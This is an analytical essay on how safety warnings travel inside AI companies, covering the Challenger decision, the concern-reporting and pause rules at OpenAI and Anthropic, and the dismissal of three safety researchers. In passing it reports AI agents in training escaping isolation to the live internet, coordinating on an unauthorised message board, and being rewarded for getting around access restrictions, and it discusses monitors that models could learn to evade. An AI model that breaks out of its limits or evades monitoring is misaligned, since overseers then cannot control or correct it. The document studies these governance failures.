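Vaughan, however, found that the managers had not broken NASA's rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Thiokol's engineers had helped justify the earlier flights, so their sudden objection contradicted years of their own analysis. Their data also looked inconsistent, because the seals had been damaged on both the coldest launch and one at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he could not quantify his concern.

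The evidence was stronger than it looked that night. The official commission later also counted the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four launches with seal temperatures of 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed the engineers' charts for obscuring this pattern, though Boisjoly and others replied in 2002 that Tufte had misrepresented their argument. Whoever was right, managers and engineers discussed the damaged flights without making the necessary comparison with the undamaged ones.

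Contractors normally had to show NASA that it was safe to fly, but Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that he felt he had to prove it was unsafe. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, by contrast, a serious alert leads to a pause unless staff can disprove it in that time.

The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI had come to treat its models' escapes as normal, since repairing each hole as it appears could be ordinary maintenance. But the response to the June 27 alert fits Vaughan's pattern fairly well. On-call staff traced the odd traffic to a cybersecurity exercise and let the test continue. Their explanation was correct, and it made the traffic seem expected. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI developer than it was for NASA, because the shuttle's joint stayed much the same from flight to flight, while each new model may be able to do things the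 last one couldn't.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer. Reviewers who see many mistaken flags can come to expect the next one to be mistaken too. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

OpenAI responded more forcefully in September, when its monitoring caught an agent in training that had reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then halted other training and testing of its most capable models, even though the breach was fairly minor. If the 30-minute rule was already in force and staff considered the alert serious, they should have stopped the run sooner.

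### When a manager is right to overrule a warning

No company could act on every objection. Suppose 12 teams can each block a launch, and each wrongly objects to 5% of safe launches, independently of the others. At least one team would then object to about 46% of safe launches, so someone has to be able to overrule objections.

Warnings also conflict. One group of researchers might want to monitor every training run, while another warns that a model trained under a monitor could learn to evade it. Both concerns are reasonable, and when Anthropic added its detection program to training in August, it modified the program to avoid rewarding evasion. A manager who acted only on the first complaint could have made the problem worse.

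Delay can make models less safe as well as less profitable. Anthropic's pauses in July and August stopped cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's slowdown also stopped safety and alignment work, so the company moved that work first when it had to transfer paused work to more secure environments. Limited internal use of the long-horizon model also revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. If managers had barred all use of the model until it was proven safe, they would have learned about those failures later or not at all.

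The usual argument that a pause only helps less careful rivals is weaker. It may sometimes be true, but managers can make it about every delay, so it can't help them decide which delays are worthwhile. It should count only if someone can say which rival would gain and what harm that would do.

A team whose job is to find danger has reason to report too much of it. If the team misses a disaster, everyone will know, but few people will blame it for delaying a launch by an unnecessary week. The manager of a product team has the opposite incentive, because everyone notices a late launch. It would therefore be unfair to discount the safety team's claims because of its incentives without doing the same to the product team's. It is better to ask both for evidence. If a researcher brings ten transcripts in which the model lied, the manager can read them and check the claim, even if the researcher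 is biased.

### What a sound refusal contains

A manager who goes ahead despite a warning should write down the reasons, name the person responsible for the remaining risk and say what would make the company reconsider. The two OpenAI employees were reportedly told that the reason was the release schedule, but the Times report doesn't mention anyone being named responsible for the remaining risk or any conditions for reconsidering.

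A better reply might have said: "We will start the tests on Monday because we need the results to decide which safeguards to build. We think the isolation is sound, but you are right that nobody is reading the agents' reasoning. Priya will read a sample every day. If any agent reaches the internet or contacts another agent, she will stop the tests, and we will not restart them until you and she have both seen the fix." This would still have been a refusal, because the tests would have started on time. But if Priya had read a sample every day, the company would probably have discovered the July message board within a day or so, before the attack began.

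A manager who overrules an engineer's warning should give reasons that address the particular danger. If he says only "We take safety seriously," she can't tell whether he thinks she is wrong about the mechanism or accepts the risk because the benefit is larger. She can look for more evidence if he thinks she is wrong, but if he accepts the risk, more evidence may not help, and she needs someone who can challenge his priorities. The person responsible for responding to the warning should also be able to stop the work without asking whoever is responsible for the deadline.

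A company should choose an observable trigger for acting on a warning before the work starts, because once a test is running, staff can nearly always find an innocent explanation for a strange result. OpenAI had a rough plan of this kind before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. It had agreed to release an earlier version of the model if the hurried tests found anything alarming.

A trigger for stopping work offers little protection if one person can waive it without others knowing. In July 1985, after hot gas had burned through a main seal on one flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches until the problem was addressed. The manager of the booster programme waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last. The senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the constraint.

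## How is a concern supposed to travel inside a company?

Suppose an engineer is checking a training environment where an agent must retrieve a file from behind an access restriction. She finds that agents earn full marks if they get around the restriction and nothing if they stop and report it. The run has two weeks left. She thinks the run is teaching the model to treat restrictions as problems to solve, and she wants someone to pause it until the company fixes the environment.

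Nobody has broken the law, and perhaps nobody has broken a company rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their procedures for us to trace most of the path her concern would take to someone who could stop the training run.

### At OpenAI, from the manager to Compliance

She would normally start with her manager or whoever built the environment. OpenAI (2026) says in its Raising Concerns Policy that ordinary discussion is often the best way to handle a safety concern, because judging one takes a lot of context. That is good advice here, since the person who built the environment might agree within an hour and remove it. Under this policy, OpenAI expects managers to listen and escalate promptly, but doesn't give them a deadline or ask them to write anything down. If her manager promises to look at the environment after the run, nobody above him will know that she raised the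 concern.

At any point she can also go to the Compliance team or its Integrity Line, which lets her report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Her concern qualifies because OpenAI accepts any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in alignment work and weak monitoring. The 2024 version focused on misconduct (OpenAI (2024)).

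Compliance tracks the concern and consults experts on the subject. Its goal is to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, not to decide whether she is right. If the head of the run already knew about the environment and chose to keep it, Compliance could close the case without anyone testing her prediction. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says none of this is a formal investigation.

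This approach could help by getting a warning to people who would otherwise never hear it, as happened with news of the agents' message board. It would help much less when the person in charge has heard the warning and disagrees. The policy also doesn't require the experts consulted to be independent of the disputed run.

Time is another problem. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days, but it makes neither commitment for safety concerns. A 30-day limit would still be too slow for the engineer, because her run would end more than two weeks before the deadline and the policy doesn't provide for pausing a run during a review.

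An employee with a concern about training might get a stronger process if she could accuse somebody. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an investigator would gather documents, interview people and try to reach a finding. She could ask for an investigation if a colleague had knowingly broken a rule about training environments. If he had made an honest mistake, or no such rule existed, she would get only a review of her concern, although the effect on the model would be the same.

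### Who at OpenAI can stop the run?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI, it judges how capable frontier models are and whether their safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, the company documents the group's recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, so the group can argue for stopping a training run but can't order it.

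The framework also fits her concern poorly. It mainly covers what models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, while the engineer is worried about what the model is inclined to do. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, but it needs them during development only if it reaches the "Critical" level. She could correctly argue that a habit of getting around restrictions makes a model that is good at hacking more dangerous, but she would have to make that connection herself.

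OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee provides independent oversight on behalf of the board. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaying a release wouldn't stop a model from learning unwanted behavior during training, and it has no effect on a model meant only for research.

The staff on call could probably stop her run fastest. Since the attack, OpenAI has allowed staff who respond to the most severe alerts to end an experiment themselves, and the 30-minute rule sets when they should pause one. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. For reinforcement learning, it is setting thresholds for when to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run.

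OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, whether a person or a monitor notices it. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If the list had existed in May, the team that saw agents using the message board would have had a clear reason to report it.

These rules would help the engineer if she had transcripts of agents getting past the restriction. If she had only read the scoring code and worked out what it would reward, she would have no behaviour to report and would again have to rely on her manager and Compliance. It is also unclear who would settle a dispute about stopping the run, because in August OpenAI was still clarifying who could pause work after an incident and who could approve restarting it.

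### At Anthropic, a strong channel for a narrow purpose

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three ways for staff to report safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggestions on improving safety, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The engineer's concern isn't about customers misusing a product, so the emergency system doesn't fit. She could post it on the forum, but the forum is for suggestions, and she needs a decision within two weeks.

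The anonymous channel comes with the most commitments. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises that staff can choose who receives a report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly and document what it finds. It must also update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not confirm, and notify the board promptly if it confirms one that involves a serious safety risk. If a report is about the officer's conduct, staff must be able to send it to a board member.

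But the engineer can use this channel only if they suspect that Anthropic has broken its policy, which isn't mainly a set of rules about how to train models. Suppose the company had stated in its latest Risk Report (a public assessment it produces every three to six months) that staff check every training environment before use, and nobody had checked this one. That still might not be a violation, because Anthropic promises either to keep doing what it describes in these reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. It could comply by disclosing the lapse months later.

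In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy, according to its change log (Anthropic (2026)). This would suit the engineer, because she could ask about her concern without accusing anyone.

### How a Risk Report carries objections to the board

She could also object when Anthropic prepares its next Risk Report. After the company's experts write a draft, Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. Anthropic then sends their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

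Her evidence would be relevant even if nobody had broken a rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have given the models the report covers pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. A training environment that rewards getting around restrictions is evidence against that claim, though perhaps only weak evidence if it is one of thousands.

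Until July, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with as little removed as possible. Anthropic's reason was that, as the company grows, some information is too sensitive to circulate widely, which is reasonable. But an engineer who knows about a particular fault may no longer see the relevant passage.

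More seriously, her run could start and finish between two reports. The board and the Trust also normally hear of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But they have to approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other developers' models would pose the danger anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic can declare in these reports that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. The company could therefore accept the engineer's concern and overrule it in the same report.

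The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the clearest authority to stop her training run, because the policy lets them decide on development as well as release. But Anthropic firmly commits to delaying development only for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and only if the company has a clear lead or every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. In other cases it promises to "strongly consider" a pause.

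In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is mostly fair, since the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. But the board must approve each change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so executives couldn't quietly rewrite a rule to excuse a training run already under way.

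### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about the other three companies. None of them had published an internal whistleblowing policy as of January 2026, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in the industry who raise concerns. Its assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), was mainly about OpenAI.

However, all three have published safety frameworks. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind says that internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the company's plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. In its framework from the same month, Meta commits to stop developing any model that poses a critical risk the company can't reduce. In August 2025, xAI wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise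 the chance of a catastrophe. It also wrote that its employees have whistleblower protections for reporting imminent threats to public safety to the government.

These documents don't make clear how the engineer's concern would reach anyone with the power to act. Google and Meta also have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against staff who report violations, but she isn't reporting a violation.

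| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Yes, for any safety concern | Yes, for suspected breaches of its scaling policy | General misconduct channels | General misconduct channels | No published policy |
| Access to the board | Compliance may pass a concern to the safety committee | Quarterly updates on reported breaches; staff feedback on Risk Reports | No published route for safety concerns | No published route for safety concerns | No published route |
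| Training as well as release | Staff can report either; the committee's announced power is over release | Executives decide on both; the anonymous channel requires a suspected breach | Framework is mainly about capability levels | Framework covers development and release | Unclear for training runs |
| Power to halt | Chief executive; on-call staff after severe alerts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils review plans; final authority unclear | Company promises to stop at critical risk | Company promises a temporary shutdown in extreme cases |
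| Protection from retaliation | Promised for good-faith concerns | Promised for reports of breaches | General code of conduct | General code of conduct | Stated for reports of imminent threats to government |
| Published statistics on concerns | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and with the EU's whistleblowing directive. Specialists, including an employment lawyer and a professor who studies whistleblowing, contributed to the analysis and reviewed it. AIWI sent the results to OpenAI and, after the company revised its policy in January 2026, checked which recommendations the new version addressed.

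AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way, so the improvements can't all be credited to AIWI. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, and no promise to publish figures on how the system performs. It also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

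AIWI counts the deadlines of two business days and 30 days as an improvement, but OpenAI sets them only for reports of misconduct, so the policy is somewhat weaker for the engineer than the rating suggests. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and acknowledged that OpenAI may do things its policy doesn't mention.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Outside experts then grade each company. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an earlier edition of the index found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had no public whistleblowing policies. Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting violations.

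In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades cover everything from risk assessment to information sharing, so readers can learn little from a C+ about whether anyone would listen to the engineer. Both assessments also reward companies for publishing documents. This is reasonable, since staff can't rely on a promise they have never seen, but a company with an unpublished policy might still handle her concern well.

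### What evidence is there that anyone uses these channels?

There is little public evidence that an employee's concern has ever gone all the way through one of these procedures. OpenAI reports that its repairs after the July attack went through its established safety governance processes, and names the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. This suggests that the two bodies examine a serious incident afterwards, but it doesn't show that they heard from worried employees beforehand. The two employees who complained about monitoring wrote to executives, and the public account of their emails doesn't mention Compliance or the Integrity Line.

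Some staff can reach the board directly. In their October open letter, the three dismissed researchers wrote that Mikita Balesni had coordinated his work on monitorability with OpenAI board members and executives and had their support, according to Financial Express. If so, at least one researcher could discuss a concern about model design with directors while he still worked there. A less prominent engineer might not have had that access. The researchers addressed their letter to the board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, but they had already lost their jobs.

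In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had violated its own policy by finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving out some standard techniques for finding out what a model can do. It found these lapses in a review of its own compliance and doesn't mention a report from an employee. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. That may well be true, but under the longer interval, a similar delay the following year would no longer have been a violation that an employee could report.

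On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company wanted six more weeks for staffing and technical changes, and that Amodei called the step proactive rather than a response to a safety problem. The decision shows that a chief executive can delay training at considerable cost, but not that an engineer can persuade him to.

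Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its training environments is closer to her case, but the company did not cite a report through the anonymous channel as a reason for it.

### Why a channel for violations doesn't suit a prediction

Records and interviews can often show whether somebody broke a rule, but not whether a prediction is correct. The engineer's colleagues may agree on every fact about the environment and still disagree about what the model will do later. If an investigator marks her report "unsubstantiated", the board can't tell whether somebody tested the prediction and found it false or nobody tested it.

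In a 2024 open letter, employees of OpenAI and other developers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). They asked for a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, according to AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers demand safeguards*. The experts are important because a director who receives a warning about a reward function may not know whether it is serious and may ask the head of the run, who has already rejected it.

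Anonymity also helps less with a technical dispute than with an accusation of fraud. If only four people have worked on the environment, the details will probably reveal who wrote the report, but nobody can check her claim if she leaves them out. She also can't go through the transcripts with a sceptical colleague. OpenAI's Integrity Line partly solves this by letting Compliance write back to her, but the exchange would be slower than a conversation.

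Reporting a violation also means accusing somebody, and the colleague who built the environment may have made an ordinary mistake. If the engineer has to accuse him to get a proper investigation, she may stay quiet, or he may respond by defending the environment instead of fixing it.

OpenAI avoids much of this by treating safety concerns separately from misconduct and acknowledging that people can disagree about them in good faith. But it sets no deadlines and doesn't require a finding. Anthropic requires a prompt investigation and a written record, but only for suspected breaches of its policy. The engineer needs a process that separates safety concerns from misconduct, as OpenAI's does, and requires a prompt investigation and a written record, as Anthropic's does.

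A better channel would let her report a prediction even if no rule had been broken, and would send it to a technical reviewer who had not worked on the run. The reviewer would ask her what she expects to see, then look for it. He could count how often the model gets around restrictions in unrelated tasks, comparing a copy saved before the environment was introduced with the current one. If the figure had risen from 1 task in 100 to 9, he would have good reason to recommend a pause. If it had stayed at 1, she might accept that the harm was smaller than she had feared. He would need to finish within a few days, before the run ended.

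## What happens to employees who press a concern?

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently expressed alarm in public about the direction of AI development, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say this was a pretext. An engineer worried about a training environment has to decide whether to speak up before the dispute is settled, so it could influence her whichever side is right.

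### From a leaked story to three dismissals

The trouble started with The Information's September 1 story about the design of GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that it was investigating a leak. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help read the agents' logs. The team found Signal chats with Greenblatt, set to delete automatically, on some of the phones. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

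Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. In their October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source and say the story damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of talking to the site.

The three describe being given different reasons, so each dismissal needs to be considered separately.

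Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company's head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He had talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

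In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a reprinted NPR report, Balesni says he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In August he and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

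Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year earlier. According to Financial Express, the executive's messages appeared alongside her own in her phone's mail app. In September she opened a sensitive message from the executive's inbox by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself but did not explain what it objected to.

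Some headlines oversimplify the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* attributes all three to Signal, but only Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages. The company says it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

### OpenAI's reply, and what remains unknown

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and protect open discussion with outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. They wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

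OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement, carried by The Indian Express, that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave neither outlet an example.

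So nobody outside the dispute knows what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It is also unclear what the information was about. The Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times describes a suspected leak about the designs of OpenAI's models. But *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean its computer systems instead. The three researchers also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They say that OpenAI never asked them about it and that the allegation is mistaken.

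Much of the public evidence fits either side's account. A careful researcher might use disappearing messages so that someone who stole his phone couldn't read them, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice", but someone passing on secrets would use them too. The deleted messages might have incriminated the researchers or cleared them.

OpenAI's failure to give the three a written explanation is suspicious, but a company that expects a lawsuit may also say as little as possible. thezvi suggests OpenAI may have learned from firing Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, when it gave him a specific reason and looked worse for it. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which would normally protect the employees. But Balesni has invited the company to raise its concerns with the three directly, which it could do without publishing anything.

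OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism before October. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired him for a critical post. Managers could still have wanted to be rid of someone who had pressed for months on monitorability and METR's access, and a real breach of the rules would have given them an opportunity. A breach and his pressing could both have contributed to the firing.

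After the Journal described the phone checks, Balesni wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Investigators under pressure to find a leaker could easily have read too much into deleted messages, without anyone intending to punish a critic.

In a letter dated October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Full answers would settle much of the dispute. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but all three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

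*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Its co-authors, who include people who support AI whistleblowers, are right that this looks contradictory. It would look less so if OpenAI showed that the researchers had shared things it never agreed to share, but the company has not shown this.

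The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it on November 16 as one of four outside assessors, but the access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. However, Balesni himself, quoted in thezvi, says that in the week he left, auditors were already negotiating over terms that sounded "not even close" to that promise. The restrictions therefore probably had other causes, even if the firings made them easier to impose.

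### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI's critics were quick to suspect retaliation partly because the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, a practice Vox reported in May 2024. Staff who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

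Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Even if OpenAI never used that power, the threat could still have kept employees quiet.

OpenAI stopped using the non-disparagement terms, released most former employees from them and gave up its claimed right to cancel vested equity. In October 2024 it also published a policy on raising concerns. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said the company deserved credit, but that people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

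In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a whistleblower's reward. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC does not appear to have made any public finding on these allegations.

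The exit agreements limit how much anyone can learn from the years before May 2024. If few former employees criticised OpenAI in 2023, that might be because they were content or because they had signed an agreement not to criticise it. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and most didn't know the agreements existed because they were secret.

### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). VentureBeat counted 11 signatories from OpenAI and two who had worked at DeepMind.

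"A Right to Warn about Advanced AI" asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, would give employees a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns, and would support a culture of open criticism. They would also not punish employees who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had already met much of the first request by the time the letter appeared. The last is much harder for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

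Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the open letter's signatories for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as a warning, because nobody could test such vague claims. But the signatories' main complaint, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* explains, was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from taking their concerns outside. The letter's vagueness therefore doesn't show whether they had nothing specific to reveal or knew a lot but could not legally reveal it.

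Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is some of the best evidence of fear. The four OpenAI employees probably had the most recent knowledge of the company's models, but readers could not find out what they worked on or ask them questions.

### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns no longer has a job to lose, and the warning may get more attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman endorsed the idea of "pacing" frontier AI research.

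Like the earlier departures from OpenAI, Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he was sincere but not that he was right. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. That report was public and about another company's models. Anyone who had already raised their estimate of the risk after reading it would count some of the same evidence twice if they raised it again because Coxon resigned.

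Outsiders could learn more from his resignation if it were based on something only Anthropic's staff could see. Suppose two engineers leave the same company. One says that AI is too dangerous to build. The other says that she left because her manager twice refused to let her check a training environment, and she gives the date of each refusal. They may have given up the same amount of money, but only the second has given a regulator something specific to investigate.

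Resignations also change who is left. If the ten most worried people in a team of thirty leave, the team will seem calmer on average, although nobody has changed their mind and the models are no safer. The company also loses the people most likely to object to the next training run. Coxon can no longer read transcripts from Anthropic's training runs, so any warning he gives about its next model will have to rely on what others tell him.

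### Signing together

Employees usually give up less by signing a collective letter than by resigning. "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it. According to the fired researchers, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Wang also signed it, and the fired researchers credit her in their letter with coining the word "pacing", which the petition popularised.

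A company can fire three people much more easily than 394, so a petition may reveal opinions that employees would not risk expressing alone. The number of signers also makes it less likely that OpenAI retaliated against employees simply for signing, since it could have punished hundreds of people for that.

A large number of signatures doesn't show how many people had seen a danger themselves, since most signatories had presumably read the same news about Hugging Face. If Wang's guess is right that signatories made up 8 to 10% of staff at frontier developers, these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, most of whom work on things other than training or safety. It is also hard to infer much from the roughly 90% who didn't sign, because some disagree, some never saw the petition, and some may have worried about their careers.

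A breakdown of the petition's signatures by job would be more useful than the total. If 30% of the people who run reinforcement learning had signed and only 8% of everyone else, those closest to the training would be unusually worried, and outsiders would have good reason to ask them what they had seen. If the rates were the same, the petition would mainly show how common a general belief about AI was. The organisers could publish this breakdown without revealing who signed.

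### How fear changes the signal

In the worked example, 50 of 1,000 training runs end in a serious incident, and warnings precede 60% of those runs and 20% of the safe ones. To show why fear is damaging, the table compares these warning rates with the rates in three hypothetical cases where fear changes them.

| Who speaks up | Warnings | Risk after a warning | Risk when nobody warns | Incidents without a warning |
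|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a concern | 220 | 14% | 2.6% | 20 |
| Half of them, at random | 110 | 14% | 3.9% | 35 |
| Only people who are nearly certain | 29 | 34% | 4.1% | 40 |
| Mostly people far from the run | 200 | 5% | 5% | 40 |

If fear silences half of the staff at random, the remaining warnings are as accurate as before. A manager who checks only how often warnings prove right won't notice a problem, even though 15 more incidents now happen without warning. The absence of objections also becomes weaker evidence that a run is safe, because the risk of a run that nobody objected to rises towards the 5% average for all runs.

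If only people who are nearly certain still speak, then in this example they warn before 20% of bad runs and 2% of safe ones. Managers hear nothing before 40 of the 50 incidents. Yet the company may think that its staff have improved, because managers hear fewer complaints and a larger share of them turn out to be correct.

The last row is the worst for the company. Only a handful of people work on a run, so those who know most about it are easy to identify and may have the most to fear. If they go quiet, most of the remaining objections will come from people with general worries about AI, who object to 20% of runs whether they are safe or dangerous. The manager's estimate of the risk then stays at 5% whether or not anyone objects.

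Fear of being fired also skews warnings toward the extreme. An engineer who might lose her job for speaking up is unlikely to risk it over a training environment she thinks is slightly faulty, but she may if she expects a catastrophe. Her managers would then hear about extinction but not about the faulty environment, which they could check and repair quickly. They might even conclude that safety staff always exaggerate.

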